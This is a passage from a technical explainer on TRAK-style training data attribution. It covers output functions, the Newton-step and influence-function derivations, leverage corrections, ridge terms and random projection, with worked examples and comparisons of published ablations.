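A more informative test would compute TRAK scores with each output in turn, hold everything else fixed and compare the linear datamodeling scores (LDS). The ablations in Park and colleagues' paper vary the projection, the number of models and the terms of the formula, but not the output function. *Better Training Data Attribution* reports that some output functions work better than others, but gives no figures. For diffusion models, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) compares output functions by LDS.

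*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared output choices for language models by a different measure. It introduced TrackStar, a relative of TRAK, and tested how well it retrieved training passages that state a given fact. The mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct passage, was 0.295 with the loss, 0.293 with the margin and 0.288 with the raw logit. The similar scores for loss and margin are not surprising, because TrackStar multiplied each token's margin gradient by $p-1$, which turns it back into the loss gradient. The two versions could therefore differ in little beyond the curvature matrix. Only the logit version drops information about rival words, and it did slightly worse.

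Published LDS figures do not settle the matter either, because the models and retraining procedures differ between papers. Wang and colleagues measure the LDS on margins, while *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) measures it on losses. With one retrained network per subset, this difference would not matter for a single target, because the loss always falls as the margin rises, so the two rank the subsets in exactly opposite orders. When the results are averaged over several networks per subset, the rankings may no longer be opposite. Suppose that two networks trained on subset A give the correct class probabilities of 0.999 and 0.1, while two trained on subset B both give 0.6. Subset A then has the better average margin (2.35 against 0.41), but B has the better average loss (0.51 against 1.15).

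### Matching images with captions

CLIP is a model that turns images and captions into vectors and learns to give matching pairs similar ones. In a batch of $n$ pairs, let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ to caption $j$. Training solves two classification problems at once: picking the right caption for each image, with probability $p_1$ of success, and picking the right image for each caption, with probability $p_2$. The loss is $-\log p_1 - \log p_2$. Park and colleagues take the sum of the two margins as their output:

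$$f_i = -\log \sum_{j \ne i} e^{S_{ij} - S_{ii}} \;-\; \log \sum_{j \ne i} e^{S_{ji} - S_{ii}}.$$

The condition $j \ne i$ is essential. The formula printed in the paper sums over every $j$, which gives $\log p_1 + \log p_2$, the negative of the loss, instead of the margins in the line above it. Anyone who implements the printed formula would explain the wrong output. The value depends on the other pairs in the batch, so comparisons between models need to use the same batch.

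For CLIP, the reduction to logistic regression is only approximate, because the loss depends on the two margins separately and not just on their sum, $f_i$. Margins of 0 and 0 give a loss of 1.39, while margins of 3 and −3 have the same sum but give a loss of 3.10. No single factor $1-p$ therefore converts the gradient of the sum into the gradient of the loss. Using the loss gradient directly for the training pairs avoids this problem. Despite the approximation, removing the pairs that TRAK scored highest weakened the link between the target image and its caption.

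### Text and the sum over tokens

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary, which is again a classification problem. For a text whose predicted tokens have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, Park and colleagues add up the margins:

$$f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The conversion to a loss gradient now needs a separate factor for each token: $\nabla L = -\sum_t (1-p_t)\, \nabla f_t$, where $f_t$ is the margin of token $t$ and $L$ is the summed loss. TRAK instead applies one factor to the whole text, based on the mean probability. Suppose a training text has two tokens, one predicted with probability 0.999 and the other with 0.2. The correct weights are 0.001 and 0.8, but TRAK gives both about 0.4, which is about 400 times the correct weight for the token the model already predicts almost perfectly.

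This error can ruin the scores. When the TrackStar study applied the factor per text instead of per token, mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.122 to 0.001. The error probably had less effect on Park and colleagues' language experiment, because they masked only the subject or object of a fact and so had few tokens to add up. In that experiment, removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest did lower the model's accuracy on the facts.

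Even with the right weights, a sum over tokens can hide a training example's effects. An example that raises the margin of one token by 2 and lowers that of another by 2 gets a score of zero, though it changed the answer. Only a few tokens may carry the answer, while the rest reflect grammar and format. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) broke influence down by token and found that a small language model's most influential training texts were those that shared many tokens with the completion, which a single total would not show.

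When the target has several tokens, the choice between margin and loss can change the ranking, which it does not do for a single token. Summed margins weight a token predicted with probability 0.999 as heavily as one at 0.6, while summed losses nearly ignore it. The loss is therefore better for studying tokens the model predicts poorly, and the margin for studying those it already predicts well. Answer length also affects the result, because longer answers add more terms to the sum. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses the mean loss over the answer's tokens, leaving out the prompt, and compares gradients by cosine so that long answers do not dominate. When the answer depends on one word, explaining that word alone is usually clearer.

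### Differences between two answers

Often the real question is why the model prefers one answer to another. A natural output is then the difference in log-probability:

$$m = \log p(\text{answer A}) - \log p(\text{answer B}).$$

Anything that raises both answers' scores equally, such as familiarity with the topic, cancels out. If each answer is a single token after the same prompt, $m$ is the difference between their logits.

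*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses this output to study grammar, with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they break a rule, such as "noticed themselves" and "noticed herself" after a plural subject. The study turns $m$ into a smooth loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$ with $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, because the fraction of pairs in which the model prefers the grammatical sentence has zero gradient except where it jumps. The gradient of the loss is $-(1 - \sigma(m))\,\nabla m$, so pairs that the model already gets right with confidence have little weight in the total, as confident examples do under cross-entropy.

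To test whether the contrast helps, *Under the Influence* ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, and again by that influence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The two rankings were fairly similar for facts, for "there are" sentences with quantifiers and for a rule about word order in questions. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, only the contrastive ranking reliably placed the relevant training sentences near the top. The contrastive ranking requires knowing the alternative answer in advance.

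TRAK can easily be used to score a contrast $m$ between answers A and B. Before thresholding, its scores are linear in the target's gradient, so the score for $m$ is the score for A minus the score for B, provided that the training side of the calculation stays the same. This no longer holds if each gradient is first scaled to length one, because the two answers' gradients then get different scale factors.

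### Which output for which question

| Question | Output for the target |
|---|---|
| Why is the classifier confident, or unsure, about the correct class? | Margin of the correct class |
| Why did it give this wrong label? | Margin of the predicted class |
| Why a wolf and not a husky? | Wolf logit minus husky logit |
| Which data would lower the average test loss? | Loss, summed over the test examples |
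| Why did it predict this number? | The predicted number |
| Why does this image match this caption? | Sum of the two matching margins |
| Why did the language model choose this word? | Margin of that token |
| Why this answer and not that one? | Difference in log-probability |

A bad choice of output can often be detected before any retraining. If the output barely varies between networks trained with different seeds, it has probably saturated, and the margin is worth trying. Infinite margins mean that the code computes them from rounded probabilities. If the same training texts rank highest for every question, the output probably reflects the texts' format, and a contrast or a single token may help. The linearity check can also compare several candidate outputs using the same pair of short training runs, and a much larger error for one of them is a reason to avoid it. If many retrained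 models are available, the most reliable sign of a bad choice is that a datamodel predicts the output poorly despite ample data, because then no set of additive scores will predict it well.

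## Computing the scores from gradients

After linearization, TRAK estimates how a logistic regression would change if one training example were missing. Daryl Pregibon derived a good approximate formula for this in 1981, as a way to find observations that have an unusual effect on a fitted model. TRAK applies his formula to projected gradients and leaves out two of its terms.

### One Newton step

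Take an ordinary logistic regression first, with input vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Flip the sign of every input whose label is −1, so that the margin of example $i$ is $x_i^\top \theta$ and every label is 1. As before, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. The total loss has gradient $-\sum_i (1-p_i)\,x_i$ and Hessian

$$A = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top = X^\top R X,$$

where $X$ has the inputs as its rows and $R$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$.

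At the optimum $\hat\theta$ the gradient is zero, so the pulls $(1-p_j)\,x_j$ of all the examples cancel out. Without example $i$ they no longer do, and the loss on the remaining examples has gradient $(1-p_i)\,x_i$. Newton's method responds by subtracting the inverse Hessian times the gradient:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta - (1-p_i)\, A_{-i}^{-1} x_i, \qquad A_{-i} = A - p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top.$$

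Further steps would converge on the retrained parameters, but Pregibon's approximation stops after one. (In linear regression with squared error, one step gives the exact answer.)

This still seems to need a new matrix inverse for each of the $n$ examples. The Sherman–Morrison identity avoids that. It gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of the form $x x^\top$ in terms of the old inverse, and here it yields

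$$A_{-i}^{-1} x_i = \frac{A^{-1} x_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i^\top A^{-1} x_i.$$

The example's leverage, $h_i$, lies between 0 and 1. Removing the example shifts the parameters in some direction, and $h_i$ is the share of the curvature along that direction that the example supplies. If $h_i = 0.9$, removing the example leaves a tenth of that curvature, so the parameters move ten times as far as they would if the curvature had stayed the same.

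Multiplying the parameter shift by the target's input $x$ gives the effect on its output:

$$f(z; \hat\theta) - f(z; \hat\theta_{-i}) \;\approx\; \frac{(1-p_i)\; x^\top A^{-1} x_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

The derivation that Park and colleagues give contains two slips. Their general Newton update has a plus sign where it needs a minus. Their formula for two-class models, which takes the raw score as the output, omits a factor $y_i$ for the label, so every training example labelled −1 gets a score of the wrong sign. Neither slip affects scores computed from margins, because the gradient of the margin already contains the label's sign.

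### The simplified score

To apply the formula to a network, replace each $x_i$ with the projected gradient $\phi_i$ and the target's input with $\phi(z)$, and take the probabilities from the network itself:

$$\tau_i^{\text{full}}(z) = \frac{(1-p_i)\; \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top R\, \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\; \phi_i^\top (\Phi^\top R\, \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i.$$

Park and colleagues drop the denominator $1 - h_i$ and the weights $R$, because neither improved the results in their tests. What remains gives the scores of all $n$ training examples at once, as a row of numbers:

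$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\, \Phi^\top Q,$$

where $Q$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $1-p_i$. A positive score still means that the example's presence raises the output. The number itself no longer estimates how far the output would move, though, because the dropped terms affect its scale.

For other losses, $-\ell'_i$ replaces $1-p_i$, and the second derivatives $\ell''_i$ replace the weights. For the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_i - f_i)^2$, $-\ell'_i$ is the residual $y_i - f_i$ and $\ell''_i$ is always 1. Keeping or dropping $R$ therefore matters for classifiers and language models but not for least-squares regression.

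Computing the scores takes little time once the gradients are available. The procedure builds $\Phi^\top\Phi$ by adding up $\phi_i \phi_i^\top$ one batch at a time and factorizes it once, then solves one $k \times k$ system and takes $n$ inner products for each target. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $k = 4{,}000$, building the matrix takes roughly $8 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications and factorizing it takes fewer than $10^{11}$, while the inner products for each further target take only $2 \times 10^8$. TRAK with 20 models took 20 minutes on the CIFAR-10 test set, while Park and colleagues estimate that Koh and Liang's iterative method would take about 20,000 minutes, extrapolating from a small sample of targets.

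Summing the simplified scores for any target is a quick test of the code and the training. At an exact optimum $\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\phi_i = 0$, so the scores from a single model trained on all $n$ examples add up to zero before thresholding. A total that is large compared with the individual scores points to a bug, heavy weight decay or training that stopped short of a minimum.

### The influence function and the choice of matrix

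The same scores follow from Koh and Liang's influence function, without any mention of Newton steps. Replace its Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix

$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\, g_j g_j^\top,$$

which keeps the curvature of the loss and ignores that of the network. The loss gradient of a training example is $-(1-p_i)\,g_i$, so the influence function becomes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(z)^\top G^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i) \;=\; (1-p_i)\; \nabla f(z)^\top \Big( \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\, g_j g_j^\top \Big)^{-1} g_i.$$

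The factors of $n$ cancel, and after projection the right-hand side is the numerator of the full formula. An influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix is therefore the Newton step without the leverage correction. TRAK is the same except that every weight in the matrix is set to 1. Park and colleagues mention the connection to influence functions as another way to motivate their score, but it holds exactly only for the weighted version.

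Related methods often use the empirical Fisher matrix instead. Apart from an overall factor of $n$, all three matrices are sums of $\phi_i \phi_i^\top$ and differ only in how much each training example counts:

| Weight of one example | $p_i = 0.1$ | $p_i = 0.5$ | $p_i = 0.9$ | $p_i = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton, $p_i(1-p_i)$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Empirical Fisher, $(1-p_i)^2$ | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
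| TRAK | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all the training examples had the same $p_i$, the three matrices would be proportional and rank the examples identically. The differences matter when the network is sure of some examples and unsure of others, in which case the empirical Fisher gives most of the weight to the examples the network gets wrong.

Wang and colleagues compare TRAK with Fisher-based influence functions and stress the similarity between the Gauss–Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher, which in theory approach the same limit as the data grow. The two-class case shows why. If the labels occurred with the model's own probabilities, one label would have probability $p$ and Fisher weight $(1-p)^2$, and the other would have probability $1-p$ and Fisher weight $p^2$. The average Fisher weight would be $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is the Gauss–Newton weight. But a network that has fitted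 its training set is right about those labels far more often than its probabilities would imply on new data, so the two matrices can differ greatly for real training sets.

### TracIn, a method without the inverse

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids matrices altogether. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on training example $i$ lowers the target's loss by about $\eta\, \nabla L(z, \theta)^\top \nabla L(z_i, \theta)$. TracIn adds up this quantity over checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ saved during training:

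$$\text{TracIn}_i(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t).$$

This amounts to replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, as Wang and colleagues note. The resulting score estimates how much the training steps on example $i$ helped the target. It does not account for other examples that could have had the same effect if example $i$ had been missing.

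Duplicated examples show how TRAK's scores differ from plain inner products. Suppose that a training set contains fifty copies of one example, each with projected gradient $(1, 0)$ and $p_i = 0.9$, and that nothing else in the set has a gradient in that direction. For a target with gradient $(1, 0)$, the plain inner product multiplied by $1 - p_i$ gives each copy a score of 0.1, or 5 in total. In TRAK the relevant entry of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is 50, so each copy scores 0.002 and all fifty together score 0.1. The small score per copy is appropriate, because removing one copy would hardly matter. With 20 models each on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.271 for TRAK and 0.056 for TracIn. Neither sampling more checkpoints nor switching to cosine similarities improved TracIn much.

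### A worked example

Suppose that there are three training examples with gradients projected to length 2, and that the target's projected gradient is $(1, 0)$. Then

$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Phi^\top \Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} = \frac{1}{3} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The target's gradient times the inverse is $(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$. The inner products of this vector with the three training gradients are $\tfrac{2}{3}$, $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, and multiplying each by its $1-p_i$ gives the simplified scores. The probabilities are assumed for this example. They could not come from an exact optimum, where the vectors $(1-p_i)\,\phi_i$ would sum to zero.

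| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score without the inverse | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Simplified TRAK score | 0.067 | 0.133 | −0.067 |
| With the weights | 0.54 | 0.86 | −0.65 |
| With the weights and leverage | 1.04 | 4.44 | −2.22 |

A plain inner product gives example 3 a score of zero because its gradient is at right angles to the target's. The inverse also accounts for example 3's indirect effect through example 2, which depends on both parameters. If example 3 were removed, the second parameter would fall, the fit to example 2 would get worse, and the first parameter would rise to compensate. That would raise the target's output, so including example 3 lowers it. The inverse also reduces example 2's score from four times example 1's to twice, because only part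 of example 2's effect is on the parameter that matters to the target.

Restoring the weights turns the matrix into

$$\Phi^\top R\, \Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.33 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each weight is at most 0.25, so the matrix shrinks, its inverse grows, and the scores become six to ten times larger. The scores of examples 1 and 3 grow by larger factors because example 2, about which the model is least sure, has the largest weight and links the two parameters more tightly than before.

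The leverages are 0.48, 0.81 and 0.71, so the last correction multiplies the scores by about 1.9, 5.2 and 3.4. Without the weights, all three leverages would be $\tfrac{2}{3}$, and the correction would triple every score without changing their relative sizes.

All four versions rank the three examples in the same order, but their scores differ in size. The full formula predicts that the target's margin would drop by 4.44 without example 2, which is over thirty times that example's simplified score.

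### What each term contributes

Park and colleagues tested the terms on CIFAR-2 with gradients projected to length 2,000:

| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| Simplified score | 0.499 |
| Simplified score with leverage | 0.499 |
| With the weights and leverage | 0.430 |
| With the weights | 0.403 |
| Simplified score without the factor $1-p_i$ | 0.391 |
| Simplified score without the inverse | 0.056 |

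Nearly all of the performance depends on the inverse. Without it the LDS falls to 0.056, which is also what TracIn scored on this dataset with 100 models. The factor $1-p_i$ is worth about 0.11. It keeps examples that the network already predicts with near certainty from getting high scores, since they contribute little to the fit. (The LDS also depends on whether one averages this factor separately across models.)

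As in the worked example, the leverage correction has no effect on its own and gives a small gain once the weights are included. CIFAR-2 has 10,000 images, and when the matrix is invertible the leverages add up to $k = 2{,}000$, so they average $2{,}000 / 10{,}000 = 0.2$. A typical correction would then multiply a score by about 1.25. If most images get a similar factor, the ranking of the subsets and the LDS hardly change.

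### Why the correct weights gave worse scores

It is harder to explain why adding the weights lowered the LDS by almost 0.1, since they belong in the formula. Tong and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out approximation adds an error smaller than the influence by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$, but their proof is for the full formula, so it does not support leaving the weights out.

One likely cause is an unstable matrix inverse. If the network gives 9,000 of the 10,000 training images a probability of 0.999 and the other 1,000 a probability of 0.7, the weights are about 0.001 and 0.21. The 1,000 uncertain images can span at most 1,000 of the 2,000 directions in the projected space. In the remaining directions, the weighted matrix contains only contributions that are 210 times weaker, and inverting it magnifies any noise the gradients have there. With equal weights, all 10,000 images help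 determine the matrix in every direction. A ridge term would limit this problem, but Wang and colleagues list zero as TRAK's default. The ablation therefore can't separate the effect of the weights from that of an unstable inverse.

The test itself may also favour the simplified score. The weights describe the curvature at the trained network's parameters, which is the right information for predicting the effect of a tiny change in the data, but the LDS involves retraining on half the data. An image's probability may fall from 0.999 to 0.7 when many similar images are removed, which raises its weight 210-fold. Equal weights are wrong for the original network but may be a better average over such a large change.

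TRAK's usual procedure also departs from the derivation by training each model on a random subset of the data but building $\Phi$ from all $n$ examples. The network's predictions tend to be less confident on images it never trained on, so these images get large weights in $\Phi^\top R\,\Phi$ even though they were not part of the training loss. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes.

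Other experiments support using more accurate curvature estimates. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong and Mlodozeniec, 2025) compared increasingly faithful approximations of the Hessian on a controlled classification task and found that better approximations consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the loss in score quality came from errors in the eigenvalues of K-FAC, a common approximation that builds each layer's curvature matrix from two smaller ones. For diffusion models, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* reports that an estimate of the Gauss–Newton matrix worked better than the empirical Fisher, and that correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues helped in every configuration. That study did not directly measure how close each approximation came to the true matrix.

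The study describes the empirical Fisher as the matrix that TRAK uses. This is accurate when the output function is the loss, because $\phi_i$ is then a projected loss gradient, but not for a classifier that uses margins. The study therefore compares the first two rows of the table of weights above (Gauss–Newton and the empirical Fisher), while Park and colleagues' ablation compares the first and third (Gauss–Newton and equal weights). Equal weights can do better than Gauss–Newton on CIFAR-2 even though the empirical Fisher does worse than Gauss–Newton elsewhere, because the empirical Fisher gives confident examples even less weight than Gauss–Newton does.

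The simplified score is still the sensible default for ranking training examples with a classifier. Someone who already has the retrained models needed to compute an LDS could easily try the weighted version too, but would need to tune the ridge term separately for each score because the weighted matrix is much smaller.

### When leverage matters

Plain influence functions also lack the leverage correction, and they are known to underestimate the effects of removing data. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes restoring the correction by dividing each example's influence by $1 - h_i$, then adding up the results for all the examples to be removed. The prediction is still a sum of individual scores, and the same matrix inverse can be used for every group of examples. A full Newton step for the whole group would be more accurate, but it has neither of these properties.

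They tested it on logistic regressions that classified images, texts and sounds, mostly from features computed by pretrained networks, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled predictions were nearly always close to the results of retraining, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. The two kinds of prediction agreed when there were many more examples than parameters or when regularization was strong.

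If all the leverages are about the same, ordinary influence is too small by a roughly constant factor, which does not change the ranking. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, this is why influence functions often rank groups well even though they get the sizes of the effects wrong. But for a classifier of cats and dogs, groups that the two researchers had picked by different rules needed such different corrections that ordinary influence ranked them in the wrong order.

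*Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on rankings in logistic regressions on synthetic data, with twice as many parameters as examples. Under weak regularization, the leverages averaged about 0.69, and Kendall's $\tau$ between the estimated and true influences was 0.88 for the ordinary influence function and practically 1 with the correction. Under strong regularization, the leverages averaged about 0.05, and both methods ranked the examples perfectly.

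The estimates are least accurate for single examples with very high leverage. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) estimates how much an example's own loss would rise if it were left out, to gauge how easily an attacker could tell it was in the training set. As $h_i$ approaches 1, the ordinary influence function captures only a fraction $2(1-h_i)^2$ of the true rise, and the Newton step a fraction $2(1-h_i)$. At a leverage of 0.9, these fractions are about 2% and 20%. Even the Newton step falls well short because the loss curves upwards while the estimate is linear, which is another reason to explain a margin instead of a loss.

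Removing many examples at once requires a further correction. Later in 2025, Rubinstein and Hopkins noted in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that removing $s$ random examples lowers the total curvature to about $(n-s)/n$ of its original value, so they multiply the rescaled influences by $n/(n-s)$. In tests on synthetic data and film reviews, this brought the accuracy close to that of a full Newton step, particularly for large removals. In an LDS test with half-size subsets, the factor is 2 for every subset, so it changes the size of the predicted effects but not the LDS.

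These tests all used logistic regressions, where the linear model is the actual model. Whether the leverage correction is worth adding to TRAK depends mostly on the average leverage, $k/n$. With $k = 4{,}000$ and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the average leverage is 0.08, and the correction is probably negligible for most images. With $k = 512$ and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it is 0.51, so the typical score would double and some would grow much more. At $k = n$, without a ridge term, every leverage equals 1 and the corrected formula divides by zero.

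## Setting the projection dimension and the ridge term

For $k > n$, TRAK's matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has no inverse, and for $k$ a little below $n$ the inverse is unstable. The standard remedy is a ridge term, a positive constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal:

$$\tau_i(z) = (1-p_i)\; \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1} \phi_i.$$

Multiplying a gradient by the inverse matrix divides its component along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue. Directions in which the training gradients hardly vary have tiny eigenvalues, so they get very large weights. A ridge term caps these weights at $1/\lambda$. A small $k$ also reduces them, by mixing the weak directions with stronger ones, so the best value of each setting depends on the other. Park and colleagues left $\lambda$ out, which made $k$ the only control. Later variants, including some for diffusion models, use both.

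### The case for random projection

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, concerns $n$ vectors of any dimension $d$ that are all multiplied by the same random matrix, which has $k$ rows and independent entries with variance $1/k$. If $k$ is at least a constant times $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$, then with high probability the distance between every pair of vectors changes by a factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The bound does not depend on $d$, which for gradients is the number of network parameters. For 50,000 training images, the natural logarithm of $n$ is about 11, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires a $k$ of about 1,100 times a modest constant.

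The projection also approximately preserves inner products, with an error of about $\varepsilon$ times the product of the two vectors' lengths. For two long gradients that are nearly at right angles, that error can be larger than the inner product.

Park and colleagues justify the projection by these inner products. When a network trains by gradient descent in very small steps, its output on $z$ changes at the rate

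$$\frac{d f(z)}{dt} = -\sum_i \ell'_i\; \nabla f(z_i)^\top \nabla f(z).$$

If the gradients stay constant, they affect training only through their inner products. A linear model on the projected gradients should then train nearly the same way as one on the full gradients. Wojnowicz and colleagues (2016) had already proposed projecting before computing influence for large regressions in *Influence Sketching*.

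### Why preserved distances are not enough

The gradient-descent argument works for a short stretch of training, but influence depends on where training ends. The weakest directions take longest to fit, and an error in the inner products that hardly matters early on can outweigh them by the end. Hu and colleagues make the objection in terms of the influence formula, which requires inverting a matrix. Projection changes that matrix, and the lemma does not control how the inverse changes.

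The leverages show how large the change can be. Let $r$ be the rank of the curvature matrix, which for a large network is usually close to $n$. Computed from full gradients without a ridge term, the leverages average $r/n$, or about 1. Projection to $k < r$ dimensions lowers the average to $k/n$, however well the distances survive. (Tong and colleagues derive a related shrinkage, by a factor of about $k/d$.)

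For a precise statement, let $F$ be the curvature matrix, averaged over the training examples, and let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of a training example and a target. The influence before and after projection is

$$\tau_\lambda(g, g') = g^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-1} g', \qquad \tilde\tau_\lambda(g, g') = (Pg)^\top (P F P^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} (P g').$$

When $\lambda = 0$ and the matrix is singular, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse and ignores the directions with eigenvalue zero. Hu and colleagues prove that without a ridge term, the projected influence equals the true influence for all gradients in the span of the training gradients only if $P$ sends no nonzero vector in that span to zero. This requires $k \ge r$. If $k < r$, some gradient $g$ in the span has $Pg = 0$, so its projected influence on itself is zero although the true value is positive, and no bound on the relative error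 can hold for every pair. When $k \ge r$, a Gaussian projection gives the exact influence with probability one.

The experiments in Park and colleagues' paper stay well below $n$:

| Task | $k$ | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| QNLI, with BERT | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet | 15,000 | about 1.3 million |
| Fact tracing, with mT5 | 4,000 | about 1.56 million |

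The scores were still useful. Preserving the unprojected influence exactly has limited value when there is no ridge term, because that influence can itself be a poor guide. It gives enormous weight to directions that may contain mostly noise, and a projection with $k \ge r$ reproduces that noise exactly.

### The effective dimension

With a ridge term, the rank no longer sets the requirement. What matters is the effective dimension, which counts each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ of $F$ according to its size relative to $\lambda$:

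$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda}.$$

An eigenvalue far above $\lambda$ adds almost 1 to the sum, one equal to $\lambda$ adds a half, and one far below adds almost nothing. Here is the calculation for a made-up matrix of rank 5:

| Eigenvalue | Contribution at $\lambda = 0.01$ | Contribution at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
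| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Effective dimension | 3.49 | 1.51 |

A long tail of small eigenvalues can greatly increase the effective dimension when $\lambda$ is small. If the matrix had another 5,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, they would add about 455 to the effective dimension at $\lambda = 0.01$ but only 5 at $\lambda = 1$.

Hu and colleagues show that if $k$ is at least a constant times $(d_\lambda + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ projection changes the regularized influence by no more than

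$$\varepsilon\, \sqrt{\tau_0(g, g)\; \tau_0(g', g')}.$$

This guarantee holds for all gradients in the span of the training gradients at once. The proof uses the fact that, with a ridge term, $P$ only has to preserve $F + \lambda I$, rather than $F$ in every direction, however flat. In directions where the eigenvalue of $F$ is far below $\lambda$, the ridge term dominates the sum before and after projection, so even a large relative error in $F$ barely changes the inverse. There is also a proven matching lower bound for Gaussian projections, which shows that for some curvature matrices a $k$ of smaller order than $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ fails with constant probability.

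The bound uses influences computed without the ridge term, and these can be far larger than the score computed with it. For example, if $\lambda = 1$, a gradient of length 1 in a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 has an influence on itself of 1,000 without the ridge term and about 1 with it. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound allows an error of 100, about a hundred times the score. Training gradients usually have only small components in such flat directions, so the bound is more informative for them than for an arbitrary vector.

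Hu and colleagues tested the theory with logistic regression and a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, and with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. They used 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples in each experiment, and repeated it with five random projections. The eigenvalues fell off quickly, so for moderate $\lambda$ the effective dimension $d_\lambda$ was far below the rank. The 95th percentile of the error, divided by the square root in the bound, began to fall as predicted once $k$ was on the order of $d_\lambda$.

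Anyone with TRAK scores can estimate the effective dimension by summing the ridge leverages $\phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\phi_i$. This sum is the effective dimension of the projected matrix. It cannot exceed $k$, so it underestimates the true effective dimension when $k$ is too small.

### Projecting each layer from two sides

Methods for large models often project a layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs separately, which avoids forming the layer's full gradient. If the projected inputs have dimension $k_A$ and the projected output gradients have dimension $k_E$, the projected gradient has length $k = k_A k_E$. Hu and colleagues analyse this scheme for a K-FAC curvature matrix, in which each layer's block is the Kronecker product of an input matrix $A$ and an output-gradient matrix $E$. Without a ridge term, $k_A$ must be at least the rank of $A$, and $k_E$ at least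 the rank of $E$.

With a ridge term, each side needs a projection dimension proportional to its own effective dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The relevant ridge is $\lambda$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of $E$ for $A$, and $\lambda$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A$ for $E$. The total dimension $k$ is the product of the two sides' dimensions, so it grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the error in the guarantee therefore takes sixteen times the projection dimension, compared with four times for an ordinary projection. Hu and colleagues argue that this larger dimension is necessary, and not the result of a loose proof, because each side must be accurate on its own.

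The total dimension can therefore be large even when the dimension on each side of the product is small. LoGra, a relative of TRAK for language models, defaults to $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ dimensions per layer, so the inputs are projected to only 64 dimensions.

### Leakage from unfamiliar targets

When $F$ is the empirical Fisher matrix, every training gradient lies in its range, but a new target's gradient may have a part $g'_\perp$ outside it. This part is orthogonal to every training gradient, so it adds nothing to the true influence, with or without a ridge term. Projection can mix it with the rest of the gradient, and Hu and colleagues call the resulting error leakage.

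Suppose a model has two parameters, every training gradient is $(1, 0)$, and the target's gradient is $(0, 1)$. The true influence is zero. But the projection $P = (1 \;\; 1)$ maps all of these gradients to 1, so the target looks exactly like a training example.

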